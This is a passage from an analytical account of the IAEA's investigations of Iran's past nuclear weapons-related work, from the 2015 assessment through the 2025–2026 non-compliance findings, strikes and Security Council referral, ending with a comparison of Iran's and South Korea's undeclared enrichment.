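The second statement differed from the IAEA's position in 2011, when it wrote that other uses existed, "albeit few". Robert Kelley, in *IAEA*, a commentary on the final assessment, replied that the market had been expanding since the 1940s and that companies had made millions of these detonators for purposes other than nuclear weapons. If he is right, the IAEA was correcting its earlier judgment of how unusual the technology was. That judgment matters because the rarer an item's innocent uses are, the more suspicious it is for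 a country to have it.

### Multipoint initiation

A multipoint initiation system spreads a detonation from one or a few detonators to many points on an explosive charge, so that the whole surface detonates almost at once. Iran could use a flat or cylindrical system in ordinary munitions, but a hemispherical one looks much more like half of an implosion bomb.

Member states had told the IAEA that Iran had built a hemispherical system and had tested it in at least one large experiment in 2003. The details were consistent with one another and with the publications of the foreign expert who had worked in Iran. After 2011, member states added information about smaller experiments from the early 2000s.

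Iran denied any work on hemispheres. It said it had wanted multipoint initiation for a conventional military use since the mid-1990s and had begun implementing the project in 2007. At a meeting on 30 September 2015, Iranian officials showed inspectors examples of a "ring wave generator", a component apparently meant to improve conventional munitions. They had filled several with explosive and fired them. They also said Iran had looked into a cylindrical version for an unspecified military purpose.

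Inspectors could see that the ring wave generators existed, much as inspectors in Iraq had seen rockets in warehouses. The inspectors in Iraq had also traced the tubes' tolerances through years of drawings and committee minutes, but Iran said it had never specified how the generator should perform and had taken few measurements. If that was true, inspectors had no required timing or symmetry to compare with the needs of a munition or a bomb. The generators were also not direct evidence of whether a separate hemispherical test had taken place in 2003.

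The IAEA concluded that the technology, like the detonators, had features relevant to a nuclear bomb but also suited "a small number of alternative applications". The technology looks a little more suspicious than the detonators because its alternative uses are few. But the conclusion leaves open the main factual question of whether Iran had tested a hemisphere.

The IAEA also changed its description of where the alleged test took place, from "in the region of Marivan", a town near the Iraqi border, in 2011 to "a location called 'Marivan'" in 2015. Kelley complained that the agency did not explain the change. He added that Iran had offered a visit to Marivan in 2014, and that the IAEA had declined because other sites had priority, then left the offer out of its assessment. Readers judging Iran's cooperation should have known about the offer, even though a visit might have shown little after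 eleven years.

Kelley also saw a contradiction between the two technologies. The system allegedly tested at Marivan would need only one detonator, so he questioned why the IAEA was concerned about firing several at the same time. This objection is weaker, because a complete sphere made from two such halves would still need two detonators that fired together, and Kelley himself mentions an Iraqi system with two.

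### The building at Parchin

According to the IAEA's information, Iran had constructed a building around the large cylinder reported at Parchin and used the building until late 2003. The cylinder was suspected of being a chamber for hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives squeeze a dummy bomb core while fast instruments record whether it stays symmetrical. Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives.

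The IAEA first asked to visit this location in February 2012. Later satellite images appeared to show Iran covering the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

Inspectors got environmental samples from the building only in September 2015, and Iranian staff swiped the surfaces. Tero Varjoranta, then head of the Safeguards Department, defended this arrangement in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta* (2015). He listed twelve elements of the process, including choosing the spots, testing the equipment, watching the swiping continuously and keeping an unbroken chain of custody. He said Iran had taken part in only one of them and the IAEA had worked this way with more than 40 states.

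The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reported that Heinonen, who had once held the same job, knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected its own samples. Both men could be right, because probably few of those 40 states were suspected of building a bomb.

Accounts also differed on whether inspectors were present for the sampling. Western diplomats had said that IAEA experts would oversee the Iranian technicians in person, according to Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*. Iran's atomic energy spokesman said the experts were not physically present, and the Institute for Science and International Security agreed in *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*. Amano, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, said only that the process took place "under our responsibility and monitoring". But he described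 his visit on 20 September, after the sampling, as the first time the IAEA had been to the location, which suggests that Iran's account was correct.

If the cameras and seals used to supervise the sampling remotely worked as Varjoranta described, Iran would have found it hard to swap a sample. The bigger problem was that Iran had had three and a half years to renovate the place before anyone took samples there. When Amano visited, he found no chamber or equipment, but he saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

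Laboratory analysis found none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage of chemicals for explosives. The IAEA counted this against Iran's account. Renovation weakens that evidence, because it could have removed traces of stored chemicals as easily as traces of an experiment.

The satellite evidence was better. In October 2015 Iran disputed the IAEA's images with an aerial photograph, so the IAEA obtained more images from several sources, one of them commercial. These supported the earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000, but they could not show what Iran later did with it.

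Kelley wanted the IAEA to publish the images. He also asked how Iran could have removed a chamber the size of a double-decker bus, partly encased in about 700 tons of concrete, without any satellite detecting it, when the building was still standing. This is a fair challenge, though it assumes that Iran followed the foreign expert's published design, including the concrete.

The IAEA concluded that its information "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building". It thus rejected Iran's explanation, which it had not quite done with the detonators, but it did not say that Iran had tested bomb components there. It also found that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything at the site.

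The alterations are more suspicious than Iran's clearance of Lavisan-Shian years earlier because Iran made them after inspectors had asked to visit. Inspectors still cannot tell from them what Iran was hiding, if anything, since a military explosives complex also has conventional secrets. If the building had been an ordinary chemical store, the alterations also spoiled Iran's best evidence of that.

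### Two particles of uranium

The IAEA added in a footnote that the Parchin samples contained two particles that appeared to be natural uranium altered by chemical processing. It wrote that such a small number was "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material".

*Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work* (Solomon, 2016) reported that American officials considered the uranium particles consistent with other evidence of past weapons work at Parchin. One of them conceded that the particles "by themselves don't definitively prove anything", as quoted in iHLS's *Uranium Particles Could Suggest to Iranian Nuclear Program*. Kelley called the result meaningless without background samples from the surrounding area, because nobody knew how many such particles an ordinary sample there would contain.

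Background samples and a second round of sampling in the building would both have been practical ways to make progress. In *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Heinonen described a second round as the standard next step after an inconclusive result. He found no sign in the IAEA's later reports that it had asked for one, and Iranian officials said they would not allow another visit. More sampling might have shown whether there was undeclared uranium at Parchin, a question about material well within the IAEA's usual competence, but the particles could not have shown what the cylinder was for.

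### Computer modelling

The firmest of the IAEA's four verdicts was on computer modeling, which had left nothing to inspect. Member states had reported that Iran modeled an implosion device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, and that some of the component arrangements in these models made sense only for a nuclear explosive. Later information from member states agreed with this, and one state described a 2009 project to calculate how certain "materials of concern" behave under extreme pressure.

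Iran said no such modelling had ever taken place. It explained some published Iranian papers on neutron calculations as the work of one researcher, and in April 2015 it showed the IAEA his doctoral thesis. It said its models of high explosives were for conventional weapons and refused to discuss them for that reason.

The IAEA compared the published papers with the studies that member states had described and found some similarities, including matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions. The same people may have written both. But a forger could also have copied from the published papers to make the studies look authentic, and the assessment does not explain how the IAEA excluded this possibility.

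It nevertheless found that "Iran conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" in both periods, but it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented and noted that some of the explosives modelling also applied to conventional weapons.

The IAEA could be this direct about modeling because a calculation of how a bomb core behaves is about a bomb, whereas a detonator could also be used in an oil well. Once the IAEA accepted that the calculations were genuine, it had little left to decide about their purpose, much as with the missile drawings in 2011. The weak point was the evidence that the calculations were genuine, which came largely from governments the IAEA did not name.

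Kelley objected that the IAEA had made a new allegation about work as late as 2009 without persuasive evidence. The allegation was not new, since the 2011 annex had mentioned modelling in 2008 and 2009. His complaint about the evidence is stronger, because the IAEA had adopted a claim by member states as its own finding without publishing enough for outsiders to see why.

### The other eight areas

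For four of these areas the IAEA had learned little or nothing since 2011.

| Area | Position in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Management | Before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation "suitable for" coordinating relevant work |
| Procurement | No new information, and none about attempted purchases after 2007 |
| Nuclear material | No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had already admitted |
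| Bomb components | No indications of work directly traceable to the foreign documents Iran was thought to have received |
| Neutron initiator | No verdict; one earlier indicator was weaker than the IAEA had thought |
| Test preparation | No new information |
| Missile integration | Two workshops named in the alleged studies exist and match the description |
| Fuzing | No new information |

In October 2015, inspectors visited two of the workshops described in the alleged studies documentation and found that their features and equipment matched the documents. This is modest evidence that the collection was not wholly invented, although a forger with good intelligence about the workshops could have set a fictional project in them.

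The IAEA also settled the discrepancy of 19.8 kg of uranium at the Tehran laboratory, after re-evaluating the figures in 2014 and deciding the amount was within measurement uncertainty. Kelley says the material had been under IAEA seal for years and the gap arose only because the agency had changed how it measured waste in drums. Either way, measurement and calculation settled the matter, and neither side had to persuade the other about purpose.

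### The overall findings

Overall, the IAEA concluded that "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" had taken place in Iran before the end of 2003 "as a coordinated effort", and that some activities took place later. None of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills and capabilities. The IAEA had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009, and it had found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with this work.

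The phrase "coordinated effort" is stronger than the IAEA's finding on management, which was that a structure "suitable for" coordination existed. The IAEA had also considered how well all the information fitted together, which may justify the stronger wording, but it did not explain how it got from a suitable structure to a coordinated effort. Iran had confirmed a significant part of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved but denied that they formed a weapons programme.

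In the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program*, Heinonen accepted that "no credible indications" might mean Iran had stopped after 2009. But he thought it could also mean that the IAEA had information that had not yet passed its checks, or that Iran had become better at keeping secrets. He added that Iran had not allowed the IAEA to interview key people.

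Specialists had less doubt about the earlier period. Martin Malin of the Belfer Center wrote that the world could now drop the word "possible" when describing the military dimensions of some of Iran's past work. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015), in *Initial Reactions to the IAEA's PMD Report*, thought that the inspectors had found little that was new because Iran had stonewalled them.

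Malin's conclusion seems right for the modelling, if the IAEA was right to accept the evidence. The case that the detonators and the initiation system had a nuclear purpose still depends on the modelling and the contested missile papers.

### How the Board closed the file

Besides a report, Iran wanted the Board to close the file. Its deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the powers had to choose between the old allegations and the deal, because Iran would not carry out its main commitments until the Board had done so. MEMRI (2015), an organisation that translates Middle Eastern media and was critical of the deal, published his remarks. The six powers agreed on a draft resolution before the Board met, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran's Nuclear Past, Not its Future*.

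The Board adopted the resolution by consensus on 15 December 2015. The full text is in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015). In paragraph 8 the Board "notes" Amano's assessment without mentioning any of its findings. In paragraph 9 it notes that Iran and the IAEA had carried out the road-map on schedule, and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board thus gave completion of the road-map as its reason for closing the file, and did not say whether the evidence cleared or convicted Iran. It also agreed to end its twelve earlier resolutions on Iran once the IAEA had verified the first steps under the nuclear deal.

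In *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, Emily Landau and Ephraim Asculai called the decision "political, not technical". They blamed the negotiating powers and thought the IAEA had followed its technical mandate as well as Iran's poor cooperation allowed. Their account of the Board's vote is persuasive, and the vote is a clear case of politicization in the third sense, a political decision on findings.

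The decision was not necessarily bad. The American Secretary of State, John Kerry, argued that the deal put the IAEA in a far better position to pursue future concerns, and that closing this item would not stop it from investigating new evidence. Heinonen answered that inspectors need to know how far the old work went if they are to recognise its revival. Who was right depended partly on whether keeping the file open would have produced more answers, and there was not much reason to expect that after four years in which Iran had explained so little.

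### Was the assessment itself political?

Kelley extended the charge to the Secretariat, calling the assessment "more of a political document than a technical one" because the IAEA seemed to be protecting its 2011 report from criticism. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2017) made the opposite complaint in *Revisiting Parchin*, that the inspectors had gone easy on Iran. They claimed that political pressure and fear of derailing the deal had led the IAEA to accept inadequate rules for sampling. A week before the assessment was published, Araghchi said that Amano had told him some of the points in it. Araghchi said he had commented on its weak points and was optimistic about getting them amended.

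Amano told the Board that his assessment was "factual, technically sound and balanced". In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*, he admitted that the agency could not reconstruct every detail of Iran's past activities, but said it had clarified enough to assess the whole picture.

The text gives him some support. If he had written it to please Iran, he probably would not have included the finding on modelling or rejected Iran's account of the Parchin building. Araghchi publicly objected to the passages on Parchin. Kelley's technical criticism explains the softer wording on detonators at least as well as political pressure does. The Parchin arrangement is harder to defend, because the IAEA negotiated it while the powers were waiting for the agency to close the file. But showing that pressure weakened the sampling would require evidence of what the inspectors first asked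 for.

### Both sides claim vindication

President Hassan Rouhani wrongly said that the IAEA and the Board had admitted Iran never deviated from its peaceful path. Araghchi argued more carefully that, according to the IAEA, research had taken place "in Iran, not by it". The IAEA did not state who did the work in its overall finding, but elsewhere it wrote of detonators "developed by Iran" and found that "Iran conducted" the modelling.

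Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, accepted that the IAEA had reported some research and said that every member state had a right to do such research. Hossein Shariatmadari, editor of the hardline newspaper *Kayhan*, thought the assessment was mostly damning. He warned that it endorsed American accusations and would justify restrictions on Iran for years to come.

American officials also went beyond the text. Henry Ensher, the ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board that certain activities relevant to weaponization had continued "until at least 2009". The IAEA had found some activities after 2003 and no credible indications after 2009, so by saying "at least" he suggested that the work might have gone on longer.

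The disagreement could continue because the Board had closed the file without adopting an interpretation of the findings. The questions also remained part of the inspectors' work. Arms Control Wonk (2015) predicted that the inconclusive questions would return when the IAEA tried to reach its broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. New evidence emerged before then, when Israel took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018.

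## Inspectors' reports on Iran and the use of force, 2018 to 2026

Israel presented the archive it took from Tehran in 2018 as Iran's own record of the AMAD Plan, while Iran dismisses Israeli evidence of this kind as fabrication. The IAEA (2018) responded cautiously in a statement on 1 May 2018, repeating its 2015 findings and adding that it evaluates all relevant information but does not discuss it publicly. In 2011 it had published a long analysis of contested documents. This time it studied the new material alongside its other information and, in 2019, began asking Iran about four undeclared locations.

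### The archive and the uranium traces

Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA holds the whole archive, which they say covers about fifteen major sites besides the four that inspectors investigated. They also write that Iran began building Fordow, the underground enrichment plant that became public in 2009, as part of the AMAD Plan, to make weapon-grade uranium. If they are right, the 2015 assessment was too mild, because it found only studies and the acquisition of some skills. But they wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, and their reading depends on documents that Iran does not accept.

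Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three sites, according to a report by the IAEA (2025). Iran had cleared the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, too thoroughly for sampling.

These particles gave the inspectors a stronger case than they had in 2011. Iran had to declare its uranium regardless of its purpose, so it had to explain processed uranium at an undeclared site even if nobody could prove the uranium was meant for weapons. The inspectors had also collected this physical evidence themselves.

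Iran blamed the uranium particles on sabotage in a note that the agency circulated in June 2025 as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). This is conceivable, since people who could smuggle an archive out of Tehran could presumably also have planted uranium dust. However, the IAEA said that particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as particles at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, so a saboteur would have needed matching material. Iran replied that the agency had never shared this finding, and it offered further information about a sabotage network, with documents to follow "in due course".

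### Uranium enriched to 60 percent

While inspectors were asking about work done twenty years earlier, Iran was openly producing uranium enriched to 60 percent. It did so under safeguards, so inspectors knew how much there was. By 17 May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg, 133.8 kg more than in the IAEA's February report, according to Smooth Radio's *Iran has stockpiled near nuclear weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog finds*.

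Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90 percent, one for every nine. By enriching to 60 percent, Iran had already removed nearly all the uranium-238 that has to come out to make bomb material, and its centrifuges could remove the rest quickly.

No treaty set a ceiling on enrichment. Iran had accepted a much lower limit in the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped observing it after the United States withdrew. In May 2025 the IAEA acknowledged that enrichment under safeguards is "not prohibited per se", but it called the stockpile a "serious concern" because no other state without nuclear weapons was producing uranium at this level. Iran objected that the Director General had no right to call a lawful activity a concern.

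Iran's objection is too strong. The Board needs to know about a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium even if it is lawful, and the rarity of producing such material is relevant evidence. Iran claimed that several other member states enrich to a comparable level for peaceful purposes but named none, and it did not identify a reactor or other use that needed 400 kg of this material. But "serious concern" is not a finding of non-compliance, and the IAEA had no measurement that could support such a finding. The stockpile suggests that Iran wanted to be close to having bomb material, but it does not show why.

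A clear rule did appear in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore the old UN sanctions. This also brought back the Security Council's demand that Iran stop all enrichment, so any enrichment would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But Iran, Russia and China denied that the resolutions were back in force, so governments could now argue about whether the rule existed instead of what the uranium was for. In June 2026 the three countries told the Board that the European move had no legal effect and that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired in October 2025, as Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reported.

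### The comprehensive report of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of undeclared nuclear material in Iran, covering past and present issues and using all available information. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), which Grossi issued on 31 May, includes the request in its opening paragraphs. The table compares the IAEA's conclusions on the four sites, as Albright and colleagues describe them, with the answers in Iran's note.

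| Site | The IAEA's conclusion | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | At least twice in 2003, Iran processed uranium metal to make neutron sources, which can start a bomb's chain reaction | The IAEA closed this matter in 2004 and has produced no documents for its new claims |
| Marivan | In 2003 Iran carried out four explosive tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems | The explosions disposed of old munitions, and the photographs are unreliable |
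| Varamin | Iran ran a pilot plant for converting uranium until 2003 | Workers extracted sodium sulphate there until 2004 |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored material or equipment from the earlier work there until 2018 | The site held ordinary goods and industrial scrap |

The conclusion on Marivan matters most for the old argument about purpose. In 2015 the IAEA left open whether Iran had tested a hemispherical system, and it reached no verdict on neutron sources. In 2025 it concluded that Iran had tested the system and had also combined neutron sources with smaller implosion systems and exploded them. It also assessed that Iran had planned a "cold test", which uses a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of weapon-grade material, but it did not know whether the test took place.

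A full-scale hemisphere of explosive with a neutron source is much harder to explain as civilian work than a fast detonator. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the evidence is genuine. Iran said that photographs of alleged neutron detectors at Marivan came from Israel. The IAEA visited the site and found uranium particles, but could not determine from them what kind of explosive device Iran had tested there. Inspectors did not enter the control bunker during their 2020 visit, and Iran later demolished it.

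Inspectors found no trace of sodium sulphate at Varamin. Iran answered that this did not rule out extraction there, which is fair, since sixteen years had passed and the site had been cleaned up. But Iran also had to explain the uranium found there.

The IAEA had earlier attributed a 19.8 kg discrepancy at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory to measurement uncertainty, which seemed to settle the question. It reopened the laboratory's accounts when new information suggested that the original declaration was false. It now thought scientists there had made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, some of which went into the neutron sources. It could not say whether the rest was missing, used up or mixed with declared material. Iran replied that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003 and that nothing was out of balance.

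The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. It did not call this a weapons programme in that sentence, though little else would explain implosion tests. It also found "no credible indications" of an ongoing programme of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

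Iran complained that the Board had closed all these questions in 2015. Grossi answered in an October 2026 letter that the recent resolutions concerned safeguards problems Iran had not resolved, including possible undeclared material the IAEA had identified since 2020, and not the issues in the 2015 report. He is right about the particles at Turquzabad, which inspectors found four years after the Board's decision. His answer is less convincing for the hemispherical tests at Marivan, which were clearly among the twelve areas of the earlier inquiry. But the Board had only ended its own consideration of the subject, and it could hardly have required inspectors to ignore later evidence.

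### The non-compliance resolution and the war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution.

The Board's resolution, as quoted by DW, based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities. This made the finding easier to defend, because inspectors can document an unanswered question or a demolished building, and the Board did not have to decide whether Iran wanted a bomb. The Secretariat had not declared non-compliance itself. It had written only that some of Iran's behaviour was "contrary to its obligations", according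 to *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary by Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence institute.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The United States struck three of them on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. These dates come from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian site Tabnak published in Persian.

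After the bombing began, Grossi said publicly that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. A few days earlier he had told the Board that the IAEA could not give assurance that Iran's programme was "exclusively peaceful" until Iran resolved the outstanding questions, as UN News (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because inspectors who have not seen everything may find no evidence of current weapons work and still be unable to rule it out. A government could quote the first remark to argue for stopping the war, or the second to justify it.

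Governments and analysts used the May report just as selectively. The four Western powers based a resolution on its account of poor cooperation. Albright and colleagues described "an egregious failure" and a cover-up, and left the absence of current indications out of their list of the report's new information. Iran quoted that passage prominently, along with the IAEA's acknowledgement that Iranian leaders had called nuclear weapons incompatible with Islamic law. Iran also cited the agency's figures for 2024, when inspectors spent 1,895 days in the group of 32 states without an Additional Protocol in force, 1,260 of them in Iran. But it dismissed the findings against it as based on Israeli fabrications.

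Israel did not rest its decision to attack on the IAEA's findings. According to RUSI, it cited its own intelligence.

### Inspection after the bombing

The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi, by then foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, including at the damaged sites.

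The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran comply fully, and Iran responded by cancelling the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The Board also asked Grossi to report every quarter on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium. He could not do so because Iran provided neither the information nor access to the bombed facilities.

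In February 2026, according to Newsday, the IAEA reported that Iran had let inspectors visit every undamaged facility at least once since the war, except a power plant still under construction. Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of attacks and threats.

The effect on verification was severe. The IAEA had concluded that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities in 2024, but according to a resolution published by the IAEA (2026), the agency could draw no conclusion about that material for 2025. Nobody outside Iran could verify where the uranium enriched to 60 percent was or whether all of it still existed.

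### The strikes of 2026 and the referral to the Security Council

In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle movements in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were doing. It asked for access, which Iran did not grant. At the same time, Grossi was in Geneva to give technical advice at indirect talks between Iran and the United States.

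The IAEA described the problem at Isfahan in a confidential report on 27 February. A Reuters story that day, carried by the Cyprus Mail as *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026), noted that Washington could use the report to support its case against Iran as Donald Trump massed forces in the region. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, according to the IAEA's November chronology. A further strike on 29 March badly damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab.

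The IAEA's assessment of Iran's nuclear programme had hardly changed after three months of a war meant to prevent an Iranian bomb, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). Inspectors had no access to the sites that mattered, so the unchanged assessment was not evidence that the programme had survived intact. The agency wrote in the same report that it could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium, as quoted in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026).

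On 10 June 2026 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. It also invoked paragraph 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, stating that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. Carlson had argued that uncertainty alone should not be enough to trigger this paragraph. The case here was stronger than a general suspicion, because the uncertainty concerned a specific stockpile that inspectors had once measured and that Iran refused to account for. But inspectors had lost track of the uranium partly because of an attack, so their uncertainty was weaker evidence of diversion than it would have been in peacetime.

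On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would decide what to do with the enriched uranium, with Iran diluting at least some of it on site under IAEA supervision. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum finished.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, citing news agencies, reported that the remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

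Russia, China and Iran said the decision had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Their complaint fits the third sense of politicization, a political decision on findings, but the Board is supposed to make such decisions. The legal objection is hard to sustain because Article XII.C requires the Board to report non-compliance. Russia and China can veto any new measures as permanent members of the Security Council, and the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act.

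### The Board meeting of November 2026

When the Board met in November, the two sides had not agreed on how inspections could resume. In the previous quarter, inspections had taken place only at the Bushehr power plant. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), a Reuters report of 19 November.

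Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim rather than the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In a letter of 3 November, Iran had also cited Trump's public threats of further attacks on its nuclear facilities.

The threat was real. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, and that a US military official described the strike as self-defence. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return. He had told the Security Council in October that the IAEA was ready to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns, and that the Cairo agreement might still help.

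### Iran's charge that the reports prepared the ground for war

Araghchi said that the attacks of June 2025 began less than 24 hours after the Board's resolution, and he accused the agency of giving them political cover. Israel did attack within 24 hours of the resolution, but the United States attacked ten days after it. In September 2026 Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Grossi had made the IAEA a link in a chain leading from technical reports to political justification and then to war, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

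Dolzikova answers that the Secretariat's technical staff monitor and assess, while governments on the Board make the political decisions. She accepts that the charge of politicization may have some merit when applied to the Board, but finds it unconvincing when applied to the report, because inspectors had documented the same concerns under several Directors General.

The timing does not show that the resolution caused the attack. Israel could not have prepared such a large operation overnight, and it could have chosen the date because a non-compliance finding would make the attack easier to justify. The invasion of Iraq had also shown that governments could go to war without the IAEA's support.

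Still, the division between inspectors who report facts and governments that decide is less clear than Dolzikova suggests. The Board decided what the May 2025 report would cover and when it was due. Because the Board asked for past and present issues together, the report described twenty-year-old implosion tests alongside a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Even if each item was accurate, the combination could make a present weapons programme seem more likely than the evidence warranted. If Iran is right about the source, some of the information also came from a state that was preparing to attack, which makes it partisan in the second sense, although the IAEA took the uranium samples itself.

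Iran's accusations against Grossi personally are weaker. Its mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026), though he had repeatedly condemned such attacks, including those on Iran. Mehr News Agency drew attention to his candidacy for UN Secretary-General. Running while leading a disputed investigation creates a conflict of interest. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a candidate, so he had reason to avoid offending Russia and China as well as the United States. Dolzikova herself had earlier criticised him for being too outspoken on some questions.

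Iran also put pressure on the inspectors. It withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which the IAEA said undermined the agency's work. Iran called the withdrawal its sovereign right and a response to European conduct on the Board, and noted that 125 inspectors remained in the office responsible for Iran. The IAEA also reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iran called the accusation slander.

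Iran's most serious objection to resuming inspections is that attackers could use the results. Iran has said that the IAEA would pass secrets to the states that bombed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. No published evidence shows that the agency did so. But answering the Board's request for the location of the uranium would produce a list of targets, and member states receive the agency's reports. After the attacks of June 2025, Pezeshkian asked the French president, Emmanuel Macron, what guarantee Iran had against another attack if it cooperated, a question that Dolzikova considers reasonable. A government that expects more bombing has a motive to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon, so Iran's silence about the stockpile is weaker evidence of its purpose than it would have been before the war.

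## Clear rules and political decisions: South Korea and the limits in the Iran nuclear deal

A state that enriches uranium without telling the IAEA has broken its safeguards agreement, whatever it wanted the uranium for. In 2003 Iran admitted having done this, and in 2004 South Korea admitted it too. Inspectors could establish both breaches without judging purpose. The Board still took almost two years to find Iran in non-compliance, and it never made such a finding against South Korea. This difference suggests that politics can affect decisions even when they don't depend on a state's purpose.

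### What the two countries had failed to report

Iran's admissions came in stages, often after inspectors had found something. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2003), Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride, the gas they spin, then blamed the missing gas on leaking valves. It had written off other uranium as lost in processing but used it in secret experiments. It also denied having made uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound, until inspectors detected some in its waste.

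South Korea made its main disclosure on 23 August 2004, with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium in 2000 by vaporising the metal and separating out the uranium-235 with lasers. South Korea had already admitted in March 2004 to a 1982 experiment in separating plutonium. The details are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

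| | Iran | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment work | Centrifuge tests, 1999 to 2002; laser experiments, 1999 to 2003 | Laser experiments, 2000; a chemical method, 1979 to 1981 |
| Uranium used in it | 1.9 kg of gas and 30 kg of metal | 3.5 kg of metal and 700 g of oxide powder |
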